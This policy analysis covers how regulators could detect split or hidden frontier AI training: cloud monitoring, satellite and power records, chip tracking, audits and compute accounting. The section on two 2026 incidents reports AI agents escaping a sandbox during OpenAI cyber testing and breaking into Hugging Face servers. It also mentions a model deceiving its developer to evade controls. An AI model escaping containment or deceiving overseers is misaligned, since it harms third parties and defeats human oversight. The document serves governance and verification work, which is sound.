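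The rule's limit of 12 million units of aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, so it covers one kind of splitting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer that stayed just below the limit would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit easily meets Seferis and Fist's standard at that threshold.

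However, the rule does not seem to add together a customer's contracts with unrelated data centres, or to create a shared record of each customer's total. It also does nothing about American or European developers that split a run.

The rule's future is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Both positions could help a company challenge the rule in court.

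Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider know-your-customer rules for cloud companies incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules. A European cloud company, for example, might need a clear legal basis before sending customer records to an American regulator.

### Why an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms

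Suppose cloud companies run 100,000 large jobs in a year and 10 of them are pieces of split training runs. A test catches 99% of the split jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

split jobs flagged = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

innocent jobs flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Even though the test is right 99% of the time, only about one flagged job in a hundred is part of a split run, because ordinary jobs are so numerous that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber all the split ones. A false-alarm rate of 3%, roughly what Rahman and Tajdari found when they tested for training, would triple the number of false alarms to about 3,000.

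Seferis and Fist do not expect false alarms to be a large burden, because so few companies can afford frontier training. This is reasonable if the regulator can first exclude most of the jobs. The table applies the same test to a smaller group that still contains all 10 split jobs.

| | 100,000 jobs | 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Split jobs flagged | About 10 | About 10 |
| Innocent jobs flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
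| Chance that a flagged job is split | About 1% | About 50% |

A higher size limit would leave fewer customers to check, but it could also exclude the smaller pieces of a split run. The regulator has to choose between checking many innocent customers and missing some of the runs it is looking for.

Splitting a run into many pieces also gives the regulator more chances to catch it. If a test has only a 43% chance of catching each of 10 pieces, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.57¹⁰, or more than 99%. That calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. A developer would probably disguise every piece the same way, so a test that missed one might well miss them all.

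### Checking the flagged jobs

The easiest second check is to watch a job for longer. Kimpson and colleagues used five-minute recordings for their basic test, but disguised runs were much easier to detect over a day. Recording for a day also let them set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for each run. A day is only 1% of a typical 100-day training run, so the regulator loses little time by waiting. But a longer recording only helps confirm that the job is training, so a company that lawfully trains several models will look just as suspicious after it.

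To clear that company, someone has to look at its records. Suppose a review of accounts and bills takes 8 hours and clears 90% of the innocent jobs, and a full technical review takes 200 hours. (These figures are invented.) Starting with 1,000 innocent jobs and 10 split ones:

| | Jobs | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bills | 1,010 | 8 | 8,080 |
| Full technical review of the rest | 110 | 200 | 22,000 |
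| **Both checks** | | | **30,080** |
| Full technical review of every flagged job | 1,010 | 200 | 202,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the two-stage process would need about 17 full-time staff, compared with 112 if every flagged job went straight to a full review. Even after the first stage, 100 of the 110 remaining customers would be innocent.

If the regulator stopped those customers' jobs during the review, a customer renting 5,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would lose about $1.7 million in a week. Letting the jobs continue avoids this loss, but it also gives a developer that is evading the law time to finish its model.

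The loss of privacy also grows with each stage. Billing records show how much computing a customer is buying, though not its code, and a competitor who saw them could infer that the customer is preparing a new model. A full review might require training logs, code and samples of the data. If a hospital is training a model on patients' scans, even a brief inspection could expose medical records.

Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names in reports. A regulator could then add up the compute under each identifier and ask for the name only when the total was too high. In the longer term, chips might confirm facts about a job without revealing the code or data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chipmakers would need two to four years to add this capability.

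The same companies would probably trigger the test repeatedly, because they train many models or run large services. A regulator could save time by accepting one explanation for all of a company's usual jobs. But a company with such an exemption could hide the pieces of a split run among those jobs, so the regulator would still have to check some of them at random.

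## Could authorities find computing facilities that nobody has declared?

An undeclared facility is a site with AI chips whose owner should have reported it to an authority but did not. Cloud companies can monitor jobs on their own machines, but a developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company, so an authority would first have to find the building. The American state laws do not require developers to list their computing sites, so finding undeclared facilities matters mainly for stricter rules, such as the international limits on training that several groups of researchers have proposed.

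How hard it is to find an undeclared facility depends partly on who is looking. A national regulator can demand electricity bills, building permits and sales records, and can send inspectors. A foreign state that suspects a rival of breaking an agreement usually has to rely on what it can photograph, buy or learn from informants.

### How much power the chips need

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip:

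100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW

16 × 1.3 kW ≈ 21 kW

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total power for 100,000 chips at about 150 MW, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 100 MW. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the power use of 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips use as much power as more than 100,000 homes, and 16 chips as much as fewer than 20. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, monitoring would begin at 16 H100s.

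The training times below assume the chips run at 40% of their top speed. The comparisons for 100 to 10,000 chips come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | Power | Ordinary users with a similar load | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | More than 100,000 homes | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | A paper mill or large university campus | 1 month | 10 months |
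| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | A large hospital or cold-storage warehouse | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 130 kW | A mid-size business with refrigeration | 8 years | 80 years |
| 16 | 21 kW | Fewer than 20 homes | 50 years | 500 years |

Regulators don't need to find a lone site with 16 chips to enforce today's thresholds, because such a site would need centuries to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips is a harder case because it could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about ten months while using no more electricity than a large hospital.

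Several sites can also work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which would have 100,000 chips in total but would each draw only about 6 MW. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which over five years would reduce the 130 MW in the table to about 12 MW for the same amount of computing.

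### Satellite and infrared images

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large data centres release it through outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

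The search often starts with a tip that narrows the area to look in. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and then read that some were in Madison County. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Images also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from the number and width of its fans, then calculates the power of the computing equipment:

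computing power supply = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. They expect about 80% of their estimates of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

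Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers but only 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. An analyst who assumed that the site contained H100s would overestimate its capacity by about half. An image can also reveal that a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows this for one building at the site, where turning fans left coloured traces in the image.

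Identifying who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site, also in Inner Mongolia, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Photographs of a roof also cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving a chatbot.

Satellites are much less useful for finding small sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but normally need large cooling towers or chillers. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

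Koopmanschap and Barten support their 10 MW figure with a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to establish a firm lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Some large sites are also hard to recognize. For example, Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

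Infrared images show heat directly, but free satellite data are coarse. According to Teague and colleagues, the Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres would fill only a fifth of one pixel. The commercial HotSat-2 satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a data centre is operating. Thermal images help most once someone has picked out a building to examine.

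### Electricity records

A data centre uses a steady amount of electricity around the clock, while most commercial buildings use more by day than at night. A regulator could ask power companies to list customers with steady use. The list would include many businesses that have nothing to do with AI, such as aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

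In July 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW (quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten). The figure for large sites was probably too low even then, because it left out many companies' own data centres and sites in China, and construction has continued since. Most of these buildings were not AI facilities. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power use was unrelated to AI.

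Suppose an inspector needs two working days to visit a site and check for AI chips. Visiting 1,325 sites would take 12 inspectors one year, and visiting 30,000 would take about 267. Many governments working together could still manage 30,000 visits, but that count excludes sites disguised as something else. A data centre drawing 0.1 MW could be hidden among millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone.

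Grid records also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself. Some companies build their own power plants because the local grid cannot supply enough, so a building without a large electricity bill may still contain chips. But a gas-turbine plant is visible from above, and in the United States it normally needs an air-quality permit. A regulator that checks permits and images as well as bills may find a site that the power company does not know about.

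### What chip sales records show

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, uses Epoch AI's data to put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of them and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others, some of them unknown.

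The 15% seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which compared the computing capacity of 13 large American sites, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with roughly 15 million worldwide. The comparison measures capacity rather than the number of chips, and it does not mean that the other 85% was in hidden buildings.

The located share has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December it was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Many of the newly included sites were never secret, but the researchers had not studied them before. Epoch AI still concentrates on the largest data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the remaining capacity is probably in sites it has not looked for.

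An owner can also be missing from the data for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI does not track individual chips, according to its *FAQ*. It divides estimated sales among buyers using company reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage, which works best for very large buyers. Other buyers include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own AI models, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

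Some chips are in transit. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and it can then take weeks or months for the chips to start running in a data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum may be much lower, because no single actor is likely to hold all of those chips. It could also be higher, because a known owner could put some of its traced chips in an undeclared building. Smuggled chips could also count as traced if the sales data list the first buyer rather than the company that now has them. The figure is therefore useful only as an order of magnitude.

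### Would controlling new chips leave only the old ones to find?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could greatly narrow the search by controlling new chips from the factory on. Few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory they could not monitor. If this worked, hidden sites could not get new chips, and investigators would only have to look for chips sold before the agreement began.

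Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories make the relevant ones. Many data centres hold no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors.

But enough chips have already been sold to be a problem by themselves. Suppose owners declare 99% of the 20.2 million and, for simplicity, that every chip is as fast as an H100. The missing 202,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Even if owners declared 99.9%, the missing 20,200 could still complete it in about five months. This is the worst case, since one group would have to gather all the missing chips and make them work together, but it shows how complete the initial declarations would have to be.

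Each month that governments wait also adds to the stock of chips sold before the agreement, all of which would have to be accounted for. Once the agreement is in force, some of the hidden chips will break down, but better training methods will let the rest do more, so investigators would have to keep looking for them long after the initial search.

New chips could also escape detection. Smugglers have diverted large numbers of them under current export controls, though these do not track every chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that if a dangerous run needs fewer chips, diverting enough of them in transit becomes easier. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows that a working system would also have to cover chips from Chinese designers. The paper does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part to agree on.

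Investigators would have to search for the sites holding any chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, they cannot rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden.

### Data centres under the sea

Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could train a frontier model underwater without anyone noticing. They estimated that a site with 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

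Once the site was running, other countries would have trouble finding it. Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot see a capsule 30 metres down. A thermal satellite would have to notice that the water above was warmer than usual:

temperature rise = heat released per second / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

In almost still water, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Natural variation is about 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable seas, so the warming might be noticeable. Along most open coasts, however, the current would carry the heat away, and the warming would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations.

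Underwater microphones have a somewhat better chance because electrical transformers hum at a constant pitch. Teague and colleagues calculate that a microphone could detect this hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, which would usually place the microphone inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms produce the same hum, so investigators would still need to inspect the source more closely with sonar. All of these are order-of-magnitude calculations that nobody has tested on a real site of this size.

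The construction work would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the large power cables such a site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its signal off. Few countries have shipyards that can build large pressure hulls, and satellites can watch the shipyards too.

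Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many such faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable, which in current designs means lifting the capsule out of the water. An operator could install spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible in principle but much less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

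### Informants, inspections and combined methods

A site on land has the same repair problem, so it needs technicians as well as builders, guards and suppliers, any of whom could reveal it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a 130 MW site would cost about $5 billion, and a bank handling the payments could also reveal it. A smaller site has fewer employees and suppliers who could inform on it.

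*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement to these six.

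They think a full version of any one of the six could verify compliance, including the absence of hidden sites, but the technical methods need years of development. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a site and how loyal those people are, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

Inspections are the most direct way to check a declared site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to ensure that no one removes any. Inspectors would also have to test the machines to rule out dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. In the longer term, authorities could verify a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to several servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server.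 This check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

Several weak methods can be strong together. Suppose satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing a certain site, electricity records 50%, and an informant 30%. (These numbers are invented.) If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 86%

But an underground site with its own power supply might escape both the images and the electricity records. That would leave only the informant, with a 30% chance of exposing the site. Adding a detection method helps most when hiding from it requires a different precaution from those that defeat the other methods.

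The two kinds of authority also start with very different tools:

| Method | National regulator, for sites in its own country | Foreign state, without the other country's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Available | Available |
| Drones and aircraft | Available with the usual permissions | Risky, because the other country controls its airspace |
| Electricity records | Can demand them | Only through spying |
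| Sales records | Can demand them from sellers | Only from sellers in its own territory |
| Inspections | Can order them, if the law allows | Not available |
| Informants | Can protect and reward them by law | Has to recruit them in secret |

Scher and Thiergart think that looking for data centres may be enough for national regulation, because companies are less able than governments to hide things and more likely to be reported by their employees. A company that secretly built a 130 MW site in its home country would have to deceive its power company, the local planning office and its own staff. Hiding 1,000 chips in an existing building would be much easier.

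The regulator loses much of this advantage if the site is abroad. A Californian official could ask a local company about its data centre in Malaysia but could not compel a Malaysian power company to hand over the data centre's electricity bills.

A state can inspect a rival only if the rival agrees, but even a refusal can be informative. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other countries can presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken its obligations. They add that an AI agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation.

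## How could unreported work inside a known developer come to light?

The most capable AI system that no authority has on record is probably in a well-known data centre. A frontier developer's newest model usually exists for some time before customers can use it. Epoch AI, for instance, assumes in one comparison that companies do the research computing for a model several months before releasing it. An inspector could count every chip there during those months without learning what the chips were doing.

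Some of that work is internal deployment, such as using an unreleased model to help build its successor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving the government and the public a better view of AI research done by AI systems. Other work is experiments too small to count as frontier training. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP together use as much computing as one run at California's threshold, but no current rule requires a company to list them.

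### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. A pre-release model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drove the agents, which ran code on dozens of servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

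| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

The victim went public four days before the developer identified its own agents. The pre-release model was in an internal test, and California requires no transparency report at that stage.

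The second incident took much longer to reach the authorities. It involved access in June 2026 to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report on 10 September, at least 72 days later. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but even a prompt report there would have gone to the state's emergency office, which is not responsible for warning Australia.

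Neither incident came to light through a compute threshold. A register of large training runs might have shown a regulator that the models existed, but it would not have revealed that agents had left a sandbox or opened a government portal.

Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed an intrusion into its own systems, but a small business might not have. A model that only does research inside its developer's network has no outside victim to report it. Two known incidents are also weak evidence of how many others went unnoticed.

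### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal work that leaves no trace outside the company. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

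Many engineers who could see an unreported training run do not have such a job, although California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report legal violations. Lawful activity is harder to expose. If a start-up's model falls outside the rules, an employee has no violation to report and would have to show that the model is dangerous.

A company can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a hidden run independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 10 people, it is about 10%. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer employees would need to know what a project was for.

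The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, describes signs that large majorities in Congress might support such protections and mandatory incident reporting. The president could still veto a bill, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

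### Reports from the company

Developers normally file incident reports themselves, though California's SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have filed such a report without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that rarely checks its logs may go months without having to report one.

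SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out a good deal, even for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a break-in during a cyber test met neither condition.

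Only large frontier developers send California quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and they do so whether or not an accident has occurred. These summaries are the state's only regular reports that deal directly with internal deployment. But each one summarizes the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk and need not include the number of unreleased models, their compute totals, the experiments the models ran or the share of the company's chips they used. Officials have no routine way to check a company's claim that a new model poses little risk.

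Public disclosures can also be hard to verify. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 documents from 12 model developers and found that only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable from the information released with them. The study was a proof of concept and did not show that the other claims were false, but it suggests that more reports would not by themselves let outsiders confirm what a company says.

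### Questions from the European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a request, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, including by accessing its source code. It can also fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

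Information requests are limited because officials have to know what to ask about. Each request concerns a particular provider's general-purpose model, and the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose. It could ask how much compute went into a model on sale in Europe, and the provider might mention an unreleased teacher model in its answer. Without such a lead, the Commission might never ask about a model that the provider uses only internally. The provider could also argue that the Act does not cover that model, since the law is unclear on purely internal use.

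### Outside auditors

Auditors can examine material that the public cannot see, but only if someone gives them access. Illinois law will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also require annual audits of larger developers and would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

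The bill would take enforcement away from the states. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi warned that it would rely on a single official in the Commerce Department and that nobody else could act if that official chose not to. He was giving a first reading, not a full analysis, but the concern applies to any tool that only one office can use.

Developers can voluntarily give outsiders access. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator might see an unreleased model months before a regulator hears of it. But the company decides which systems and meetings the evaluator can access, unless a contract or law settles this in advance.

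An audit's findings also depend on its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits fully cover four categories of risk. A narrower compliance audit would check whether a company had followed its published safety plan. If the plan did not mention small research runs, the auditor could find the company compliant without looking at any.

### Estimates from outside

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute without the developer's permission. If the parameter and training token counts are secret, researchers can use a formula based on the chips instead. Auditors could apply the same formula to cloud companies' billing records.

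Suppose an outsider knows that a company trained a model on 50,000 Nvidia H800 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI assumes in its comparison that training uses between 15% and 35% of top speed, which puts the total between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The outsider therefore cannot tell whether the run crossed California's threshold, even with the exact number of chips and days. In practice, outsiders usually have to guess those numbers too, which widens the range.

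Epoch AI also estimates how much computing whole companies use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other developers. The estimates include computing for research as well as for serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the chips a developer uses from those it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity.

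These company totals could expose a large omission. If Epoch AI estimated that a developer was using 500,000 chips and the developer accounted for 200,000, a regulator would have good reason to ask about the rest. But a gap of 20,000 could easily be an error in the estimate. A developer can also keep outsiders from learning most of what they need to know about a particular model by not releasing or mentioning it.

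### An account for every hour of computing

An accounting system would make it harder to leave things out, because a company would have to explain what all its chips were doing, even if nobody suspected a problem. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development would need such a system. Without one, for example, a company told to delay internal deployment could secretly run the restricted model on unmonitored chips.

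A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure whose unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one AI chip (a GPU) used for one hour.

The company first logs every job, with the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Work | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The person responsible, the code and data, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
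| Serving customers | The customer's account key, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and whether the material goes into training |
| Internal use of a model | The account key, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The person responsible, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and the jobs it watches |

The log omits transcripts the company has agreed not to keep. Entries on internal use would be the most useful for finding hidden work, since they would identify an unreleased model and point to the research it had started.

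Next, the company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. Suppose it used 600,000 hours on H100s and 160,000 hours on a newer chip that it counts as 2.5 H100s. The hours on the newer chip count as 400,000 H100-hours, so the total is 1 million.

Staff and AI systems then decide whether each job was "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more capable. This includes training stronger models, producing or filtering training data, and testing new algorithms. A safety project that also improves capability counts. Dean and Larsen accept that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how long chips were idle because they were switched off, broken or held in reserve.

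With 1 million GPU-hours, their example of a company's computing works out as follows:

| Use | Share | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 190,000 |
| Serving customers, with the material later used for training | 2% | 20,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 40,000 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 640,000 |
| Other research | 4% | 40,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **1,000,000** |

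Dean and Larsen count 660,000 GPU-hours as capabilities work by adding the customer material used for training to the research. The shares are illustrative and do not describe a particular company.

Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the chip conversion rates and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the hours in that category were really capabilities work, the sample would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one such project, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

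### What auditors check and what a 6% error means

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the computing they can see was used as the company says and that no other computing took place.

To check that the log's entries are accurate, an auditor could compare a sample of them with the code, the data and the people responsible. Checking that the log is complete requires outside evidence. Because the log includes idle time, its total should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A total of 1 million GPU-hours over two weeks (336 hours) would correspond to about 2,976 H100s. If delivery and rental records showed 3,200, the company would have had 1,075,200 GPU-hours available and would need to explain the missing 75,200.

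Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a result from real audits, and it assumes that the extra measures work and that auditors can account for nearly all the chips. When they reposted the proposal on the blog of their organization, the AI Futures Project, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

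The headline claim is unclear about what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all computing, up to 60,000 of the company's 1 million GPU-hours could be in the wrong category, and its capabilities work could be as high as 720,000 GPU-hours instead of 660,000. If it means 6% of the capabilities figure, the error is about 40,000 GPU-hours.

The difference grows if the company has agreed to a limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of all computing, or 150,000 GPU-hours in this example. With an error of 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%.

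Even the larger error would not hide a frontier training run at a company this small. At 40% of an H100's top speed, 60,000 GPU-hours comes to about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the EU's lower threshold. A developer with 100 times as many chips would have 6 million GPU-hours within the margin of error every two weeks. If it could use all of them for one run, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 weeks.

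Accounting of this kind would therefore be better at showing how a company divides its computing than at ruling out one secret model. But it would expose much more than current reports do, since the present rules let a company say nothing about most of its research. To hide a run, a company would have to falsify the log or use chips that the auditors did not know about.

### Cost, trade secrets and independence

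The cost of continuous auditing is a good reason to exempt small firms, but a much weaker reason to exempt the largest developers, whose internal models are the main concern. To illustrate with invented prices and staff numbers, 10 auditors who each work 80 hours on every two-week disclosure at $150 an hour would cost $120,000. If computing costs $2 per GPU-hour, the example company spends $2 million on it in the same period, so the audit adds 6%. A developer with 100 times as much computing would spend $200 million, and an audit team five times as large would add only 0.3%. Logging would add to the cost, but companies already need some record of who is using their chips to share them among projects.

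Companies have a stronger case on trade secrets. The full log would contain the code, data and research plans that competitors most want. Even the published shares could reveal that a developer had moved most of its chips from serving customers to developing a new model. Lifland responds that public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification, so a company could give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

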